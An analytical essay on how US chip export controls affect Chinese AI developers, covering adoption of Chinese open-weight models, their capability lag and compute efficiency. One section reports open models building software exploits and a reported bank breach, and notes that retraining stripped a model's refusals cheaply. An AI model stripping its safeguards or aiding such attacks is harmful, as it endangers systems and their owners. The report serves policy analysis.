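The use of Chinese weights is much better documented. By November 2025, Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, had said that his company preferred Alibaba's Qwen to ChatGPT for its customer service chatbot because Qwen was "fast and cheap", according to The Wire China's *Cheap and Open Source Chinese AI Models Are Taking Off* (2025). Thinking Machines Lab, a startup led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, had released a tool for customising open models, including eight versions of Qwen.

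On 20 November 2026, two Republican committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of a seven-month investigation into this trend. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China obtained documents and briefings from three American companies:

- **Airbnb** runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
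- **DoorDash**, a food delivery company, has deployed 25 Chinese model families, each of which cost at least $5,000 to run. It told the committees that replacing one of these models could take six months, but that it could switch away from most of its other uses almost immediately.
- **Anysphere**, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its own flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from Moonshot. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), this became public only after an independent developer identified the base model.

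Airbnb and DoorDash have paid the Chinese developers nothing, so sales figures are a poor measure of how widely companies use these models. Download counts are another measure. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports the committees' figure that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading open-model repository over the previous year. In the ranking the committees consulted, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

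Downloads are a rough guide to use, since an engineer may download a model, test it briefly and delete it. Traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers pay for access to many models, measures actual use. Gul reports that models from the phone maker Xiaomi accounted for nearly a fifth of that traffic within a year of their first release. But Epoch AI cautions that most people who use Claude don't go through OpenRouter, so Chinese models look more popular there than they are overall.

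For the companies that use them, open weights save far more compute than any published method. Anysphere did not need a threefold improvement in pre-training because Moonshot had already done it. The three cases are weaker evidence that chip controls backfired. In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, Smalley (2026) summarises findings that companies adopted Chinese models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise. None of this shows that a chip shortage made the models cheap, since fierce competition and state support could also have done so.

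The chairmen conclude that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. To the extent they are right, Chinese developers who distill those models and openly release the results are giving away abilities that Anthropic or OpenAI sells.

Another congressional body, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), thinks wide adoption also helps the Chinese developers. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which more users lead to improvements, which attract more users. The commission believes this keeps China close to the frontier despite its limited compute, according to The News' *China's open-source dominance threatens US AI lead*. As part of this loop, developers can use data from Chinese factories and logistics networks to improve their models.

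Foreign downloads probably contribute less to this loop. When Airbnb runs Qwen on American servers, Alibaba does not see the conversations. It can learn from improvements that outsiders publish, but so can OpenAI. The loop gives Chinese developers an advantage over American ones mainly through private data, and an open release abroad produces little of that.

### The turn towards closed releases

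Chinese developers may also publish less in future. In April 2026, Epoch AI saw signs that Alibaba was moving towards closed releases. In mid-November, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights, and said the model rivals those from Anthropic and OpenAI (Bloomberg, *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*, 2026).

Moonshot took a smaller step, releasing K3's weights under a licence that *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* describes as restrictive. The House Homeland Security Committee writes that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting overseas access to the most advanced models.

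These changes affect weights more than methods. If Alibaba keeps a model closed but publishes papers about how it works, other developers get the efficiency gain but have to do their own training. A company also cannot take back weights that people have already downloaded. Airbnb can keep using its copies of Qwen whatever Alibaba does with the next version.

Developers often release weights for reasons that have little to do with chip controls. Meta released the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023, although it could buy all the Nvidia chips it could afford. A year later its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open models were better for privacy, received more scrutiny and benefited from outsiders' improvements. Meta then moved towards closed models, and in April 2026 it said that it would "eventually" offer open versions of its next generation. Baidu moved in the opposite direction,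 giving up its commitment to closed models with ERNIE 4.5 and citing DeepSeek's example.

A developer well behind the leaders gives up little revenue by releasing its models' weights, since few customers would pay much for a second-rate model, and it may win users and a reputation. It gives up more as its models improve. That would explain why Alibaba withheld the weights of a model it considered good enough to compete with the best American ones, although other motives could explain it too.

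Government policy also matters. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and the House chairmen say that state investment funds and subsidised compute help developers bear heavy losses. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) found that Chinese developers were trying various ways to make money from open models, and described their long-term viability as uncertain.

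Chip controls could still give developers another reason to publish their models' weights, because a company without enough chips to serve its customers can let other companies serve them. Moonshot, which had to pause new subscriptions after K3's release, is an obvious candidate. But it also needs money for chips, and it would have less to sell if it gave away its best model. It is therefore unclear whether a tighter chip supply would make Moonshot more likely or less likely to publish its weights.

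### Hacking and other hazardous abilities

The access effect applies to dangerous abilities as much as to useful ones. Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous abilities to appear first in models from the developers with the most compute, and then to spread as training gets cheaper. Defenders can therefore use the better models to find and fix software flaws before attackers have comparable tools. This works less well where attack is easier than defence. For instance, a better protein model may not find a cure for a toxin that somebody designed with a slightly worse one.

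Open weights can shorten this period far more than more efficient training does. Even after a threefold efficiency gain, training a model like Grok 4 would take about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, far more than a criminal group could manage, but the group can download a model that someone else has trained. More efficient methods help the group indirectly by allowing more developers to train such a model and release it.

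According to the House chairmen, an American developer reported in September 2026 that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could, without human help, build complete exploits, which are programs that use a software flaw to break into a computer. The model was about as good at this as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. In late September and early October, an attacker breached several large South Korean banks, reportedly using an open-source Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

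How dangerous a released model is also depends on what its developer did before the release. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can train it to stop refusing. According to the House report, doing this to Z.ai's model cost about $4,400 and cut its refusal rate from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. The US standards agency NIST reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in tests by American and British government evaluators, even without such retraining. But K3 was less capable than the best American models, completing an average of 17 of 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with their 28.5.

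Moonshot tried to remove some of the hacking ability itself from K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The company had noticed that the model got better at hacking as its training grew, although nobody had set out to teach it. It traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both, kept the ordinary programming tasks, and compared the result with a version trained without the cuts.

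The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run whatever code the model supplied. The version with the security material succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks, compared with 81% for the released version.

Removing hacking skills from K3.1 Pro doubled its failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model is still very good at hacking. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives K3's score on the same test as 33.3%. Without the cuts, K3.1 Pro would have scored 57 points higher than K3, and the cuts removed about a sixth of that gain. Much of the skill evidently comes from being good at programming, which no developer wants to remove. Anyone with the weights can also train the model on security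 material again.

These figures come from Moonshot's own test, but they are still informative because few developers publish a comparison of the same model with and without such data. Moonshot says it does not want open weights to extend what attackers can do, and that K3.1 Pro still trails closed models that have been public for at least three months. It also argues that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old software that rarely gets a security review.

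One developer's restraint achieves little if others don't share it. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, and its weights were already available when Moonshot released K3.1 Pro. Moonshot's cuts would not have held back an attacker who could choose either model.

### Would tighter controls mean fewer open models?

Tighter controls would probably delay the strongest Chinese open models, by about three months if they doubled the compute gap between training runs. They could also reduce the number of open releases, depending on how many developers could still make them.

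The best open model at any time comes from a single developer that can train it and chooses to release it. China has dozens of such developers. Gul gives the example of Meituan, a food delivery company that trained its LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips. By the end of June 2026, the model was among the three most used on OpenRouter. A severe chip shortage could leave only a few companies able to train large models, and they might prefer to sell access to them rather than release them openly. But a shortage that only weakened every developer would still leave many that could release the best open model.

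Beijing could reduce the supply much faster by limiting overseas access. The limits would apply to all Chinese developers at once, including those with enough chips, but they would not affect weights already downloaded.

American developers might also fill the gap. The House chairmen want a national effort to build open-weight models that match the Chinese ones on price and performance. American companies face no comparable limit on chips, so if the effort succeeded, the best open models could move closer to the frontier. Businesses would no longer depend on Chinese developers, and American companies would decide what to remove from the training data. But a hacker in a third country could download the American weights as easily as Moonshot's.

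## What the measured lag says about the controls

If the controls hold Chinese developers back, their models should trail the best American ones by more than they would without the controls. Nobody can measure that hypothetical gap, but several people have measured the actual one. Their estimates for 2026 range from just over a month to about six months, and those given as percentages range from 3% to 28%.

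Epoch AI has compared Chinese and American models since 2023 on its Capabilities Index. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) and *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01, give figures for individual models. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports a percentage from the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence. Qi discusses the latest ranking from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models.

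| Source | Date | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023–2025 | Best Chinese and best American models | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Epoch AI | Since January 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models | 4 months on average |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 and earlier American models | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| China Daily | October 2026 | Scores of the best Chinese and American models | About 3% |
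| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and earlier closed models | 93 days |
| Qi | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.2 | 47 points against 65 |

Epoch AI's earlier figure for open-weight models was three months, so by its measure they have slipped back slightly.

### How to measure a lag

Raschka measures the lag by counting the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well as an open-weight model to when the open model's weights became public. He uses Artificial Analysis' Progress Index to compare models over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on the index. Its weights came out on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level.

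By 3 December the same model was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open one. This kind of lag grows by a day every day and drops when the follower releases something new. If Moonshot released a model every six months, each 64 days behind at release, its best model would on average be about five months behind. Lags measured on release day are therefore lower than averages over time.

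The choice of scale is harder. Any single test stops being useful once good models get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by fitting one equation to many tests at once. In its simplest form the equation is:

**score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))**

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty, and *s* is how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model scores 50% on a test when its capability equals the test's difficulty. Models don't all have to take the same tests, and nobody has to weight the tests by hand.

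### Why the answers differ

The measured lag depends most on the choice of tests. On the Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 8% lower than Claude Fable 5.2 (337 against 368). On the newest version of Artificial Analysis' main index, the gap is 28%. Artificial Analysis revised that index in late October, adding real software engineering, scientific research, harder reasoning and more private tests. Kimi ranked fourth in the world on the old version and twelfth on the new one. Qi thinks the new version is fairer because it exposes weaknesses that the older tests missed. He may be right, but Kimi's fall in the ranking came from the revised index, not from a change in Chinese AI in November.

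Percentages are a poor measure of the gap because they don't convert into time. By scaling01's early estimate, Kimi K3 scored 155.5 on the ECI, 3% below Claude Fable 5's 160. At the usual pace of 14 points a year, that 4.5-point gap is about four months of progress. Different tests also give different percentages. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives Bloomberg Intelligence's average gap for the year before June as 10–15%. Stanford's AI Index, which China Daily also cites, put the gap at 2.7% in March, during that period.

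Chinese models do better in programming than in general ability. When Kimi K3 came out, scaling01 measured its lag on Artificial Analysis' index at 1.2 to 1.6 months. Short programming problems and agent tasks, in which a model carries out a job in several steps, made up 58% of that index. On the ECI, the same method put the lag at 4.4 to 5.3 months. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old.

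All these figures measure how long ago the leaders were where the follower is now. The lag can also be estimated as the time the follower will need to reach today's frontier. The two lags differ if the leaders have recently sped up. Epoch AI puts the average gap between open and closed models in 2026 at 8 ECI points and the average lag at four months, so the leaders must have gained roughly 8 points in four months. A follower that advanced at the usual 14 points a year would need about seven months to gain as much.

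scaling01 tried a forecast of this kind for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Going by the trend for all Chinese developers, one of them would match it in March 2027, 11 months later. Going by Moonshot's own trend, it would take 8.6 months, until late December 2026, with a 90% interval that began on 7 November. Moonshot may have beaten even that. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November, is above Claude Fable 5 on the Progress Index, and scaling01 puts Fable 5 within about a point of Mythos Preview on the ECI. The comparison mixes two indexes, so it is only a hint that the forecast was too pessimistic about Chinese developers.

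Unreleased models make the lag harder to measure. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the public heard of it. Raschka counts only public models and notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. scaling01 suspects that American companies' longer safety testing hides about another month of their lead. Chinese developers presumably have unreleased models too, but less reason to hold them back.

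### Kimi K3 as a second DeepSeek moment

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, 37 days after Claude Fable 5 and a week after GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third in the world.

People saw this as a repeat of January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 surprised the markets. Another Chinese company under export controls had come close to the best American models and promised to give its model away, which made it harder to treat DeepSeek as an exception. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had also topped a world ranking for agentic programming the month before, and Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence said K3 showed that this was "not a one-off". In *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, Chow (2026) described American AI policy as at a crossroads.

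scaling01 was less impressed. Of Moonshot's 35 benchmarks, 24 tested vision or agent tasks. None tested long documents, biology or hacking, and none was a serious test of mathematics. The results supported the claim that K3 programmed about as well as the American frontier models, but not that it was better overall than Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Sol. scaling01 also thought that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back stronger models because the legal position of models with dangerous abilities was unclear.

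The comparison with DeepSeek also fails because R1 became famous for seeming cheap, while K3 was a record-sized model. K3's success is therefore poor evidence that clever methods can replace chips. K3 was not much closer to the frontier than earlier open models, either. By Raschka's measure, it was 95 days behind when its weights came out, compared with 130 days for R1 and 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which came out before both.

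### What the companies said in November 2026

Four months later, on 16 November, BIS issued the remote access rule, and two days after that an analyst asked Tencent's management about it on an earnings call. *小微日活3000万* ("Xiaowei reaches 30 million daily users"; Weixi Zhibei, 2026) gives the fullest account of the answer. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the rule set everyone in China back, that it would affect training, and that the next version of the company's Hunyuan model might take longer. Tencent had been releasing a major version about every two months, most recently Hy4 on 4 November. James Mitchell, its chief strategy officer, said that running models was different because a surprisingly small number of Chinese chips could do it well. He added that Tencent was pulling out of some contracts for computing power that it had already paid for.

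This is the most direct evidence so far that the controls delay a particular model. Executives like to blame late products on outside causes, but Lau's claim is specific and can be checked against the date of the next release. He also described the delay as temporary, and he expects Chinese suppliers to catch up, according to Caixin's *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年* (2026) ("Tencent's AI spending lowers profits and will continue until 2028").

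A day after Tencent's report, Alibaba reported that its cloud revenue had grown 53% in a year. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said he expected growth of 30–45% in the financial year that starts in April 2027. According to Rao (2026), in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* ("Cloud profits double"), Wu attributed this forecast to the new export rules and uncertain supply. Accounts differ on whether it was a cut. Wang Hanxing (2026), in *外卖翻篇，阿里把钱砸向AI* ("Alibaba moves on from food delivery and throws money at AI"), writes that the earlier target was 50%, but according to Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026), the target "remains" 30–45%.

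Wu expected Alibaba's cloud growth to pass 50% again in the second half of 2028, but that growth depends on how much computing power the company can rent out, so it is a poor guide to how good the next Qwen model will be. He was more optimistic about the model. He said Alibaba was already training it on chips from its own subsidiary, T-Head, and expected those chips to fully support very large training runs by the first quarter of 2027. If Alibaba can train its models this way, it will have dropped what Wang describes as the usual Chinese arrangement, in which companies train on foreign chips and run the finished models on Chinese ones.

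Outside forecasters were more pessimistic. Tao cites a CNBC report that scarcer Nvidia chips and limits on distillation could widen the gap between the best Chinese and American models through 2027. Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, expects the gap to widen as American companies install more powerful Nvidia chips over the next two years, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). She thinks companies that only do AI, such as Moonshot and Z.ai, will suffer most. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could be up to nine months.

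A nine-month lag would not be unusual, since Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, and at one point by 14. It also roughly fits the lag formula. If the November rule doubled the compute gap between training runs, it would eventually add about three months to the lag, for a total of six months using Raschka's figure or ten using Epoch AI's long-run average.

### Why the lag does not reveal its cause

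The effect of the controls can't be measured directly, because there is no China without them to compare against. The closest available comparison is with developers elsewhere that also trail the frontier but can buy any chip they can afford, and some of them are further behind than China. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model in December 2026, was 175 days behind the frontier when its weights were released, almost three times as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Mistral Medium 3, which the French developer Mistral released in May 2025, scores 135 on Epoch AI's ECI, against 139 for the R1 model that DeepSeek had released in January. Unrestricted access to chips is therefore not enough to keep a developer close to the frontier. The comparison somewhat favors China, because it sets the best model from dozens of Chinese developers against models from single companies.

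Comparing dates doesn't show much about the controls' effect either. The United States tightened the controls in October 2023, yet the gap on the ECI nearly closed over the following 15 months. Chinese developers were still using chips they had bought before the change, and they had just gained a way to improve their models with little compute by training them to reason. The gap widened again during 2025, which might be a delayed effect of the 2023 rule or might have another cause.

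The rules have also never worked as written. If smuggling and foreign data centres supplied a large part of China's compute, the measured lag reflects partly enforced controls, and we can learn little from it about strict ones. EconoTimes reports that prices for controlled chips have risen inside China, which suggests the chips are scarce there but doesn't show how much better Chinese models would be with more of them.

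Meanwhile, other things changed that had nothing to do with chip supply. Chinese developers distilled American models on a growing scale, and American companies changed how long they kept models private. Tencent rebuilt its Hunyuan team from scratch and, according to Lau, reached the top group in China in less than a year. Tencent faced the same export controls as other Chinese developers, so hiring and management can move a company's position as much as a change in the rules can.

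### What each argument predicts

The lag alone can't separate the two arguments, but they also make predictions about compute and efficiency. Epoch AI publishes estimates of training compute alongside its ECI scores. Those for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are its least certain:

| Model | Country | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | US | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
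| GPT-5 | US | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | US | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 140.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | China | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | China | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | China | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

The Chinese models used far less compute than GPT-5 or Grok 4, and their compute grew more slowly than the fivefold yearly trend at the frontier. DeepSeek-V3 took 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in December 2024, and Kimi K2.5 took 1.7 times as much 13 months later. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is an exception, with a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. One would expect low compute and slow growth if chips were scarce, though companies with less money would also train smaller models.

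The Chinese models also used compute more efficiently. Qwen3-235B and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b came out within two weeks of each other and used almost the same amount of compute, but Qwen scored five points higher. If ten times the compute adds about 15 points, as Cunningham and colleagues found, gpt-oss-120b would have needed about twice the compute to match Qwen. By the same calculation, Qwen was about seven times as efficient as GPT-5. Both comparisons favor Qwen, but I would not rely on either number. Epoch AI's scores are each uncertain by several points in either direction, and OpenAI may have kept its best methods out of a model it was giving away.

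With these figures, the two arguments fare as follows:

| | If the controls work | Met? | If the controls backfire | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lag | It persists, and grows if Chinese compute grows more slowly | Partly: it persists but has not grown steadily | It shrinks towards zero | No |
| Compute in Chinese training runs | Well below American levels, and growing more slowly | Yes, through 2025 | It catches up as Chinese chips replace Nvidia's | Not yet |
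| Efficiency of Chinese models | No better than American models, apart from what they borrow | Unclear | Better, by a growing margin | Partly: probably better in 2025, but the cause and the trend are unknown |

The lag did not grow even though the compute gap did. GPT-5 used about 14 times as much compute as Qwen3-235B. For a gap of that size, the lag formula gives 13 months under the standard assumptions, or 10 months if methods improve tenfold a year. The actual average was seven months. To reduce the lag that far, Chinese developers would have needed a private efficiency gain of 2.5 to 4 times.

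Supporters of the backfire argument can attribute that gain to chip scarcity. But it is also about the size of the gain Epoch AI guesses distillation might provide, and a company that trains for popular benchmarks would seem to have the same advantage. The figures are consistent with all three explanations. They do count against a simple version of the case for controls, in which a chip shortage leads directly to a longer lag.

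More recent data would help show whether the advantage is growing, as the backfire argument requires. But Epoch AI has no compute estimates for the leading American models of early 2026, so the comparison stops before then.

### The November 2026 rules as a test

The remote access rule is easier to study than earlier controls because it has a clear date and most affects companies that rent chips abroad. Tencent's executives say the rule affects the company's model training. Alibaba expects to rely mostly on its own chips after 2027. DeepSeek has used Huawei chips for some training, which is one reason Sun thinks it is better placed than Z.ai or Moonshot.

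If the controls work, companies that depended on rented Nvidia chips should now release models less often, train them with less compute and fall behind companies that didn't. If scarcity makes developers efficient enough to offset the lost chips, those companies should fall behind for a few months at most and then recover without new chips. If Alibaba's next Qwen is close to the frontier after training on T-Head chips, that would support a different backfire argument, about who makes the chips.

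Too much else happened that autumn for a before-and-after comparison to be reliable. Anthropic and OpenAI restricted distillation at about the same time, and Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China. Artificial Analysis changed its main index in late October, so a wider gap on that index may just reflect harder tests. The frontier may also be moving faster. Qi cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, probably because AI now does much of the research. If so, Chinese models could fall further behind even without a new rule.

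Distillation is the hardest of these to separate from the chip rule, because Z.ai and Moonshot probably lost access to both chips and model outputs. Comparing Tencent with Alibaba would separate the two causes better. American agencies have accused six Chinese companies of distillation, a group Osmonbekov also mentions, which includes Alibaba but not Tencent. Alibaba has its own chips, while Tencent says the rule has hurt its training. If Tencent slips in 2027 while Alibaba keeps up, chips are the likelier cause. If Alibaba slips while Tencent keeps up, distillation mattered more than most people who train models believe. Two companies are a tiny sample, and Tencent may have distilled without getting caught, but I don't know of a cleaner comparison.

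Training compute and the time between releases should show the controls' effect sooner and more clearly than the national lag, provided Chinese companies keep publishing enough for outsiders to estimate them. Doubling the compute gap should add about three months to the lag, but the lag for major open releases has already varied by more than that, from 64 to 175 days, so one or two late models would not be enough to show an effect.

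Even those will take a while, because data centres that already rent to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, and models released this winter will mostly have finished training on the old supply. The first model to watch is Tencent's Hunyuan, whose next version would arrive in early January at the company's old pace.
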